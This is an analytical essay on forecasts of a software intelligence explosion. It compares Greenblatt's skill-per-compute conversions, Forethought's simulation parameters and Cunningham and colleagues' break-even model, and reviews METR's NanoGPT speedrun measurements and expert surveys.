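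The compute is uncertain here too. Greenblatt cites OpenAI as saying that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and he finds a similar gap between o1-preview and o1 plausible. He counts only the compute for reinforcement learning, the stage that trains a model by rewarding correct answers. A reader objected that this stage may have been only about a tenth of o1's total compute. If so, total compute rose by much less than ten times, and each OOM of total compute yielded more than 1 SD. Greenblatt replied that his estimate is probably only slightly too low, because extra reinforcement learning produces most of the improvement on this kind of task.

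Some of the gain may not come from training. OpenAI tuned o1-ioi, a relative of o1, for programming contests. It reached the 93rd percentile on its own and the 98th when OpenAI had it produce many solutions and filtered them with a purpose-built selection procedure. That raised its performance by about 0.6 SDs with no further training. o3 didn't use that procedure, but it had learned to do some of the same checking while answering, so the gain from o1 to o3 probably comes from both training and extra computation at the time of use.

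**Brain size.** Among people, one SD of brain size (about 12% in volume) goes with about 0.3 SDs of IQ. Twenty increases of 12% make a brain about ten times larger, so if compute is proportional to volume, an OOM of compute is worth 20 × 0.3, or 6 SDs. Greenblatt lists several reasons to lower this estimate. If a tenfold larger brain corresponds to a tenfold larger model trained on ten times more data, compute rises a hundredfold, and each OOM is worth only 3 SDs. Ageing both shrinks brains and lowers IQ, and harmful genes may do the same, which would exaggerate the effect of size. One reason to raise the estimate is that a bigger brain gets no extra experience to learn from, while developers can increase a model's data along with its size.

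This is the weakest of the four comparisons. It involves no AI system, and it extends a correlation seen over size differences of 12% to a brain size no human has ever had. Greenblatt gives it little weight, but it still raises his estimate.

One version of AlphaGo Zero rose from about the level of the 1,000th best human player to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of training. Greenblatt estimates that this was a gain of about 1.9 standard deviations for slightly less than three times the compute, or roughly 4 standard deviations per order of magnitude of compute. He read the figures off a published graph by eye. Comparing two points in a single run can also overstate the rate of progress, because the learning rate falls during training. A larger version seems to have needed more compute to reach both levels. He thinks the original AlphaGo crossed the human range much more slowly,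 and that the returns might be closer to 1 standard deviation per order of magnitude without the program's search through possible moves during play.

AlphaGo Zero is the only one of the four that includes an AI system above the best human, and that system is only slightly above. Developers can keep rating Go programs by playing them against each other after the programs surpass all humans, but converting those ratings into SDs requires a population of human players at the same level.

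In discussion of the essay, a reader made a fifth comparison using a virology test with known percentiles for human experts. The best model rose from the 43rd percentile (GPT-4 Turbo) to the 94th (o3) in under two years, or about 0.9 SDs a year. Greenblatt estimates that effective compute grows about 15-fold, or 1.2 OOMs, a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives about 0.75 SDs per OOM, which is again inside the human range and below 1.2 SDs per OOM.

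The three comparisons that involve language models suggest 0.7 to 1.7 SDs per OOM. The higher figures come from a game and from human brains. In the 6-OOM example, a system that starts 1 SD below the best human would end about 3 SDs above the best human at 0.7 SDs per OOM, and 23 SDs above at 4 SDs per OOM.

### Better recipes and more chips do not give the same bundle

Greenblatt later clarified that his conversion applies to gains from better algorithms, not to buying ten times more chips. Some advances researchers find will only make a system faster or cheaper, so it is easier to improve skill, speed and cost together than to turn all progress into skill. He guesses that a developer who cared only about skill would get 1.3 or 1.4 SDs per OOM, barely more than the 1.2 SDs that come alongside extra copies and speed.

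The models in the evidence did not get cheaper as they got better. By his figures, OpenAI charged about 20 times as much per token for GPT-4 as for GPT-3.5. That step brought about 1 SD of skill and fewer copies for the same money, whereas his conversion gives 1.2 SDs and three times as many copies. The exams therefore can't support the whole conversion. He presents the 3× and 1.25× as speculation about what is achievable, and one reader asked for even a rough justification of them.

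He gave three reasons for going above the 1 SD that recent models suggest. The brain and Go comparisons show that higher returns are plausible. The o-series figures may be too low, because they reflect only extra reinforcement learning, not a balanced increase in both stages of training. Finally, the essay assumes that AI systems can already do all AI research, which is itself some evidence of high returns. The 1.2 estimate is therefore conditional on that assumption. He expects returns at today's level of capability to be substantially lower, and he would be sympathetic to a lower figure even after full automation, especially without a major new paradigm.

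### Does extra skill keep paying?

Being 6 SDs better than the best human might not help much in some jobs. Greenblatt suggests judging this by how much more the best people achieve than people who are merely very good. In AI research the difference looks large. For *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times faster.

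Another forecaster combined that answer with Greenblatt's conversion and calculated that ten times more effective compute would make research progress about 2.2 times as fast, whereas his own model had assumed 4 times. Some of the gap arises because Greenblatt uses part of each tenfold increase for more copies and higher speed, but the gap is large, and a feedback loop would compound it.

Whether the pattern continues above the best human is debatable. Returns could rise, because a system more able than all its predecessors might easily find many ideas that were nearly impossible for them. Kokotajlo and Lifland also see no sharp drop in returns at the top of the human range and expect a lot of room above it. Greenblatt thinks diminishing returns could plausibly set in just beyond the human range with no earlier sign. A survey of eight people about their colleagues can't settle this, since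 none of the eight has worked with a researcher 6 SDs above the best.

### Timing the climb from median to best

Greenblatt's alternative does without SDs per OOM and measures progress in time:

1. Estimate how many ordinary years of AI progress automated research would fit into one calendar year. He uses 5.
2. Find how many ordinary years AI systems took to go from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best few researchers. He supposes 2.
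3. Divide the first number by the second. The systems would move 2.5 "median-to-best" gaps beyond the best human.

For a field of 2 million, he puts the median employee of an AI company 1.5 SDs above the field's median and the best few 4.5 SDs above it. The gap between them is 3 SDs, so 2.5 gaps are 7.5 SDs, close to the 7.2 from his main method. This agreement is not independent support. At 1.2 OOMs a year, 5 years gives the same 6 OOMs as before. Two years gives 2.4 OOMs, or 2.9 SDs at 1.2 SDs per OOM, so the assumed 2 years per gap already matches the main method's rate.

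The method also needs a correction because AI systems will already be speeding up research as they approach the level of the best human experts. If they cross the gap during 2027 and progress that year runs at three times the normal rate, crossing it takes three years of progress at the normal rate. Five years of normal progress would then yield 1.7 gaps, or 5 SDs. Without the correction, the estimate would be 5 gaps, or 15 SDs.

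Step 2 can be observed only after AI systems have made the crossing. Until then it is a guess, and Greenblatt says the method can't currently predict the effects of automation. After the crossing, the method might be the best one available, because the speed would be measured just below the range being forecast. It would still assume that the pace holds above the best human. The date of the crossing may also be unclear, since a system can be far better than any human at writing code while still mediocre at choosing experiments.

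Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same gap as a measure in April 2025, before anyone could observe it. They define a superintelligent AI researcher as one whose lead over the best human researcher is twice the best human's lead over the median researcher, counted in doublings of the value of their work. If the best human's work is worth 4 times the median researcher's, the superintelligent AI's work is worth 16 times the best human's. They assume that each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies the value of an AI researcher's work by a fixed amount, so a gap twice as large takes twice as many doublings of effort.

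In the central case, human researchers with a fixed supply of chips need 10 years to build an AI equal to the median researcher and 5 more to match the best. That second step multiplies total effort by 1.5, and reaching superintelligence is assumed to multiply it by a further 1.5², or 2.25. Total effort then rises from 15 years to about 34, so the step to superintelligence takes another 19. If the step from median to best took 10 years instead of 5, the step to superintelligence would take 60. The 80% interval for the step to superintelligence runs from 2.3 to 380 years, almost entirely because the length of the step from median to best is a guess, ranging from 1 to 25 years.

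Their later model keeps the double gap as its definition of superintelligence. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) describes only some of the model's inputs as grounded in data and the rest as intuitive guesses. The model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3 SDs above the median, is 3.7 times as good as the median researcher at choosing what to investigate, and that further SDs keep multiplying this ability up to a limit. Ignoring the limit, a system at 9 SDs would be about 50 times as good. One reviewer said he had no idea whether that was true. A survey of 12 people found that the benefit of each SD stays roughly constant between the median and the top, but it covered only the human range.

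### Counting in GPTs

A simpler conversion uses past jumps between GPT models instead of comparisons with humans. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) treats 3 OOMs of effective compute as one "GPT", a jump in capability as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 or from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It converts an estimated 12 to 13 OOMs of possible software gains into about four such jumps. By the same rule, Greenblatt's 6 OOMs are two jumps, comparable to going from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

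The 3 OOMs (1,000×) of effective compute between GPT generations include both more training compute and better algorithms. OpenAI increased pre-training compute about 100× with each generation, which leaves roughly 10× for better algorithms. Davidson and colleagues estimate that effective compute has recently grown about 10× a year, so a generation takes about three years at that pace.

The convention is based on whole generations of models, a longer record than Greenblatt's pairs, and it requires no choice between tails. But it doesn't show which abilities a jump will bring. Someone who had used GPT-3 in 2020 and knew that an equally large jump was coming could not have predicted from this that GPT-4 would pass the bar exam. All the jumps that define the unit also occurred below the level of the best human experts, and Davidson and his co-authors say the translation depends on the recent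 relationship between effective compute and capability continuing.

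## How much uncertainty does this add to forecasts of a software intelligence explosion?

In his example, Greenblatt assumes a gain of 6 OOMs in the first year and works out what it would lead to. Anyone forecasting a software intelligence explosion also has to work out where such a gain would come from and how long it would take. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden made one of the most fully explained attempts in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which Forethought published in August 2025.

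"How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?" considers a company whose AI systems can do all its AI research. The company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Its stock of chips stays constant from then on, so all further progress comes from software. The paper estimates about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress within a single year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace, when better software and more compute each contributed about half.

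### Three parameters

| Parameter | Question | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | How much faster does software progress become when AI takes over research? | 2× to 32× | 8× |
| Returns to software research (r) | How many times does software double when cumulative research effort doubles? | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to limits | How far can training efficiency rise before there is nothing left to improve? | 6 to 16 OOMs | 11 OOMs |

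Forethought counts software in a unit of its own. Software doubles when an improvement helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips would. By its estimate, software in this sense has recently doubled every three months, twice as fast as training efficiency. The simulation then takes only a few lines of code:

1. Divide the three months by the initial speed-up. At 8×, the first doubling takes about 11 days.
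2. Multiply the time for each later doubling by 2^(p × (1/r − 1)).
3. Lower r by the same amount after every doubling, so that it reaches zero at the limit.

The extra parameter p measures how much a larger workforce speeds up research. At its median of 0.3, doubling the number of researchers makes research only 23% faster, because they share the same chips and duplicate some of each other's work.

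Under the formula in step 2, progress accelerates when r is above 1, holds steady at 1, and slows below 1. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before, and at r = 0.6 each takes 15% longer. Acceleration doesn't last, because r falls on the way to the limit. With the median values, r drops below 1 after about 2 of the 11 OOMs, and progress slows from then on.

Running the simulation many times with values from these ranges gives a 57% chance of three years of progress within one year and a 41% chance of the same progress within four months. For ten years of progress, the chances are 18% within one year and 12% within four months.

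The one-year figures seem to depend more on the initial speed-up than on the feedback loop. Since software supplies half of recent progress, three years of progress in one year requires software to advance 6× as fast, and ten years of progress requires 20×. The range for the initial speed-up gives a 60% chance of at least 6× and a 17% chance of at least 20×. These probabilities are close to the simulation's, so runs that accelerate and runs that slow down must roughly cancel out.

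The speed-up range comes mainly from researchers' guesses. Five researchers guessed how much faster overall AI progress would be, and their answers averaged 5×, which Forethought converts to 10× for software. When they estimated each source of speed-up separately, the answers implied 28×. A simple economic formula gave 15×. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8×, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements.

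Fast initial progress is not enough to produce a software intelligence explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different model, in which higher research productivity speeds up progress but does not affect whether each improvement leads to a larger one.

The other two parameters matter most for the extreme outcomes. In one variant of the forecast, AI speeds up research gradually over five years, the median r is 1.7, and the limits are 3 OOMs further away. The chance of three years of progress in one year rises only from 56% to 59%, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 17% to 32%.

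### The 6 to 16 OOMs

Forethought estimates the distance to the limits by starting from the human brain. A lifetime of human learning takes roughly 10^24 FLOP by one estimate. If the first AI that can automate research takes 10^28 FLOP to train, its training is 4 OOMs less efficient than a person's. Allowing for errors in both figures gives 2 to 6 OOMs. The forecast then adds possible gains beyond the brain:

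| Possible improvement on human learning | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| As much data as a brain of that size could use | 10× to 100,000× |
| Only relevant material | 3× to 10× |
| Better-prepared material | 3× to 300× |
| No biological constraints on the learning algorithm | 3× to 100× |
| The best features of many different people combined | 3× to 10× |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3× to 30× |
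| Copies that share what they know directly | 3× to 10× |

The first row applies a rule from language models, about 20 training tokens per parameter, to the brain, which has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years. The low figures multiply to about 4 OOMs and the high ones to 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and suspected some double counting, so they cut it to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs below the brain's efficiency gives 6 to 16.

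They say that all their parameters are very uncertain, and this one especially so. In an online discussion of the forecast, a reader asked why better learning algorithms should be worth 3× to 30× and not 300× or 3 million×. Davidson agreed that this estimate is especially ungrounded. He had asked people with relevant expertise to name possible improvements and guess their size. He accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulation's, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

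Another reader argued that 14 OOMs was not so extreme, since the cost of transistors fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Davidson reran the simulation, raising the upper limit from 10 to 16 OOMs beyond the brain. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points.

### How the estimate of r is built

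For r, Forethought has some data. Epoch AI's study of image classifiers found that training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling in the number of researchers. Like every observed gain, this one compares the compute needed for accuracy levels that models had already reached. Davidson and Houlden then adjust it five times:

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Image classifiers | 1.4 |
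| × 2 | Developers can use the saving to train a more capable model, which helps more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| × 1.45 | Post-training improves too | 4 |
| × 0.75 | Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| × 9/16 | The largest training runs stop growing | 1.7 |
| − 0.5 | The easiest improvements will be gone by 2030 | 1.2 |

The adjustments nearly triple the measured value of r, then reduce it to below its starting value. Any of several steps could take r across the threshold. The second row uses a factor of 2, but small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. With the other steps unchanged, the final r is 1.0 using 1.7 and 1.5 using 2.5.

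### What a faster measured rate does to r

When research effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the ratio of the two, as Cunningham and colleagues show:

**r = ln(yearly efficiency gain) ÷ ln(yearly growth in research effort)**

They estimate that research effort has roughly tripled each year. The published range of efficiency gains then gives a wide range for r:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Where the figure comes from | r |
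|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs | 0.4 |
| 2× | Bottom of Anson Ho's range | 0.6 |
| 2.5× | Gundlach and colleagues, frontier-sized runs | 0.8 |
| 3× | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.0 |
| 10× | Ho's best guess | 2.1 |
| 50× | Top of Ho's range | 3.6 |

Raising the annual efficiency gain from 3× to 10× multiplies r by ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or about 2.1. Ho's claim in the Epoch AI newsletter that this change should raise existing estimates of r "several-fold" is too strong. Because r counts doublings, even tripling it would take an efficiency gain of 27× a year.

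The correction to Forethought's figure is even smaller. Its image-classifier rate and post-training adjustment together amount to about 4× a year, so using 10× instead multiplies r by 1.7, which would raise the median from 1.2 to 2.0. If the whole range shifted with it, the chance that r starts above 1 would rise from 58% to about 81%.

The growth of research effort is also uncertain. If the 10× figure includes better data and post-training, the effort spent on those has to count too. Ho adds that software progress may have sped up recently, so the older, slower rate may have been right for its time. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. They kept their estimate of threefold growth in research effort because they don't know how large that share is. If effort had also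 grown 10× a year, r would return to 1.

### What counts as a year of progress

The measured rate also sets the unit in which Forethought states its results. It assumes that effective compute has been growing 10× a year, so 6 to 16 OOMs become 6 to 16 years of progress. If training compute grows 5× a year, the answer depends on how fast software improves:

| Software progress a year | Growth in effective compute a year | 6 OOMs | 16 OOMs |
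|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 15× | 5.1 years | 13.6 years |
| 10× | 50× | 3.5 years | 9.4 years |

At the rate in the second row, even 16 OOMs amount to fewer than ten years of progress. More than ten years of progress in one year would then be impossible, although the AI systems at the end would be exactly the same. A faster measured rate therefore makes acceleration look more likely, because it raises r, but makes the explosion look smaller when counted in years.

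It is unclear from Forethought's own inputs which rate to use. Forethought assumes that training efficiency doubles every six months, which is 4× a year. With compute growing 4× to 5× a year, effective compute would grow 16× to 20× a year, not 10×.

### From OOMs to research ability

The forecast also depends on how much better at research an AI becomes with each tenfold increase in effective compute. Forethought assumes that each doubling keeps improving capability as much as it has in recent years. With its median values, a tenfold increase makes research about four times as fast.

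As the previous section described, Davidson checked this model against Greenblatt's conversion and got 2.2 instead of 4. Using 2.2 would lower the median r from 1.2 to about 0.7, but 2.2 covers only the gain in skill. Adding the extra copies and speed in Greenblatt's conversion, at the simulation's own rates, raises 2.2 to about 3.4 and r to about 1.1. The same guesses about skill can therefore put r on either side of the threshold, depending on whether one also counts copies and speed.

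Even if AI's research ability improves rapidly, its other abilities may not. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones that matter to the wider economy, and the feedback loop depends only on the narrow kind. AI could improve quickly in software, games and mathematics, where feedback is fast and checkable, while progress in messier fields stays slow. An efficiency gain measured on an index of mostly checkable tests could then be accurate for AI research but too high for everything else.

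### If larger runs produced the gains

Other evidence points to a lower r. The estimates above attribute efficiency gains to research effort. If much of the measured progress came from running a few good designs at ever larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, then the estimates attribute to effort gains that came from compute. Ho argues in the Epoch AI newsletter that existing models of the explosion therefore overstate r, perhaps drastically. The gains from larger scale would stop if the supply of chips were fixed.

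Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

**capability = min(A, T) × T**

While A is below T, better algorithms raise capability. Once A reaches T, they don't raise it further until somebody builds a larger cluster. AI researchers could keep inventing better algorithms, but these would only help with training runs too large for existing clusters.

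Ho says he knows of no model that explicitly counts larger training runs as a source of software progress. Forethought does allow for them, through the factor of 9/16 in its chain of adjustments. This factor is Epoch AI's 9-month halving time for image classifiers divided by OpenAI's 16 months. Davidson and Houlden attribute the difference to OpenAI's use of a fixed accuracy level, but some of it may come from the retraining of older networks mentioned earlier.

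Gundlach and colleagues' rates give another estimate of the same step. Progress of 1.5× a year in small runs and 2.5× at frontier scale suggests multiplying by 0.44 instead of 0.56. That lowers the median r from 1.2 to about 0.9, just below the threshold. Also using the faster 10× rate raises it to about 1.6, though both corrections are rough.

One main reply to the argument about larger runs is that researchers look for methods that suit their budgets. AI companies have been expanding their clusters, so they have mostly had reason to look for methods that work at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI systems told to improve themselves on fixed hardware might find methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Ho accepts this in principle but thinks such methods are probably hard to find, since otherwise people would have found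 them already.

The second reply is that if better training data accounts for much of recent progress, an AI company might sustain an explosion by building better practice environments for its models, without larger training runs. Ho considers this important but doesn't know how far it could go, and he notes that data improvements might depend on scale too. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering pre-training text gives a one-time boost. They expect that AI systems could do more of the work of making post-training data.

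A shortage of chips for experiments could also hold back research. In Forethought's formula, thinking can partly replace experiments, so 900 times as much thinking with the same chips still amounts to 30 times as much research input. If thinking can't replace experiments, most of the extra thinking is wasted. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, used changes in the relative prices of researchers and compute to estimate how far one can replace the other. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

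### Returns on a fixed target

The NanoGPT speedrun avoids the problem of growing runs. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible on eight chips of a set type. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the record from about 45 minutes to under 2. In July 2026 METR estimated how much human work these improvements took by interviewing two leading contributors and having an AI model judge the effort behind each record. Since early 2025, each 1% reduction in training time has taken roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500.

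That cost stayed about the same while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. This is surprising, because improvements usually get harder to find. If the cost never rose, there would be no upper limit on r. METR doubts that the pattern, which covers only one doubling of speed, would hold over a wider range.

A direct calculation from the same figures gives a much lower r. Since early 2025, the total value of the work has grown about fivefold, from $50,000 to $250,000, or 2.3 doublings. Training time fell by 57%, or 1.2 doublings of speed, so r is about 0.5. But the $50,000 leaves out the published research that early contributors borrowed. If that research was worth another $450,000, total effort grew from $500,000 to $700,000, only half a doubling, and r is about 2.5. So r can be well below or well above 1 depending on how much earlier work one counts, even with the target and the hardware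 fixed.

METR also tested AI agents on the speedrun, spending up to $10,000 on each run. The best, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found real improvements of about 1.5% and 1%, while two older models found no improvements that held up. The agents' most cost-effective work came early in their runs, and beyond about $3,300 of spending, human researchers would have achieved more for the same money. The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Developers have since released stronger models, so this result is weak evidence of what AI can do now.

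### A break-even point

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to guess the limits by asking only whether progress would accelerate today. In their model it does if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

- r, which they set at 1, using 3× a year for both efficiency and research effort.
- The rise in Epoch Capabilities Index score when efficiency increases. They use a slope of 6.5, which means ten times more effective compute adds about 15 points.
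- The increase in research effort from each extra point.

The first two multiply to 6.5, so the break-even value for the third is 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point. To estimate the actual value, Cunningham and his co-authors compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, well below 15%. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

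This result also depends on the measured rate of software progress. At 10× a year, r is 2.1 and the break-even point falls to about 7%, so the estimated 9% would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. But the slope of 6.5 doesn't fit a rate that fast. Software progress of 10× a year would add 15 points a year, and 4.5× growth in compute would add another 10, yet the best models have gained only about 15 points a year in total. To match that record, ten times more effective compute would have to add only about 9 points, close to the roughly 11 points implied by the slope within Meta's Llama families. The break-even point would then be about 12%, still above the estimated 9%.

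In a METR note (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill, who co-wrote the full paper, call the calibration "very loose". They are least certain about how strongly more capable models speed up algorithmic progress. This effect seems to be getting stronger. The full paper argues that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Neither Cunningham nor Whitfill thinks the evidence rules out a long and rapid acceleration.

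### What forecasters expect

In an August 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert saw a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of accurate forecasts, put the chance at 8%. Both figures allow for the possibility that nobody automates AI research by then, while Forethought's 60% assumes that somebody has. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance of an AI system that could build its own successor by the end of 2028. His forecast is only about automation, and progress could still slow down afterwards.

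If AI research becomes fully automated, Ho expects progress to speed up, but he puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at only about 15%. At 10× a year, that is five years of progress. In Forethought's simulation, the chance of ten years of progress in one year is 18%, so the chance of five must be higher. Ho became more doubtful about an explosion while writing his Epoch AI essay, mainly because of compute bottlenecks.

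### Which uncertainties could better measurement reduce?

| Uncertainty | Effect on the forecast | Could measurement reduce it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly efficiency gain at reached levels | r between 0.6 and 3.6 | Yes, if developers share compute figures |
| Growth in research effort | Can halve r or double it | Yes, from developers' spending records |
| Share of gains due to larger runs | Median r of 1.2 or 0.9 | Partly, with controlled runs at several sizes |
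| Length of a "year of progress" | 6 OOMs equal 3.5 or 5.1 years | Yes, and quoting OOMs avoids the problem |
| Research effort gained from a more capable model | Above or below break-even | Partly, with trials repeated for each new model |
| Initial speed-up | Largely sets the 60% | Partly, as AI does more of the research |
| Whether AI can find gains that need no larger runs | How soon a compute bottleneck stops progress | Very little until such systems exist |
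| Research ability per OOM above the best humans | How fast the loop accelerates | No |
| Distance to the limits | Mostly the chance of ten years or more | No |

Better measurements today would mainly show whether r starts above 1. They would give much less information about how quickly r then falls, which determines how long an acceleration lasts. Forethought assumes that r falls steadily to zero at the limit, but says this could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse early if further progress needs huge experiments, or stay high until the last order of magnitude before the limit.

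Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt", in which AI speeds up only some of the steps in training a model. Suppose training has two steps that each take half of the compute, and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient. The total falls by slightly less than half, and the other step uses almost all the remaining compute. During the spurt, r could measure well above 1 even though the acceleration was about to end.
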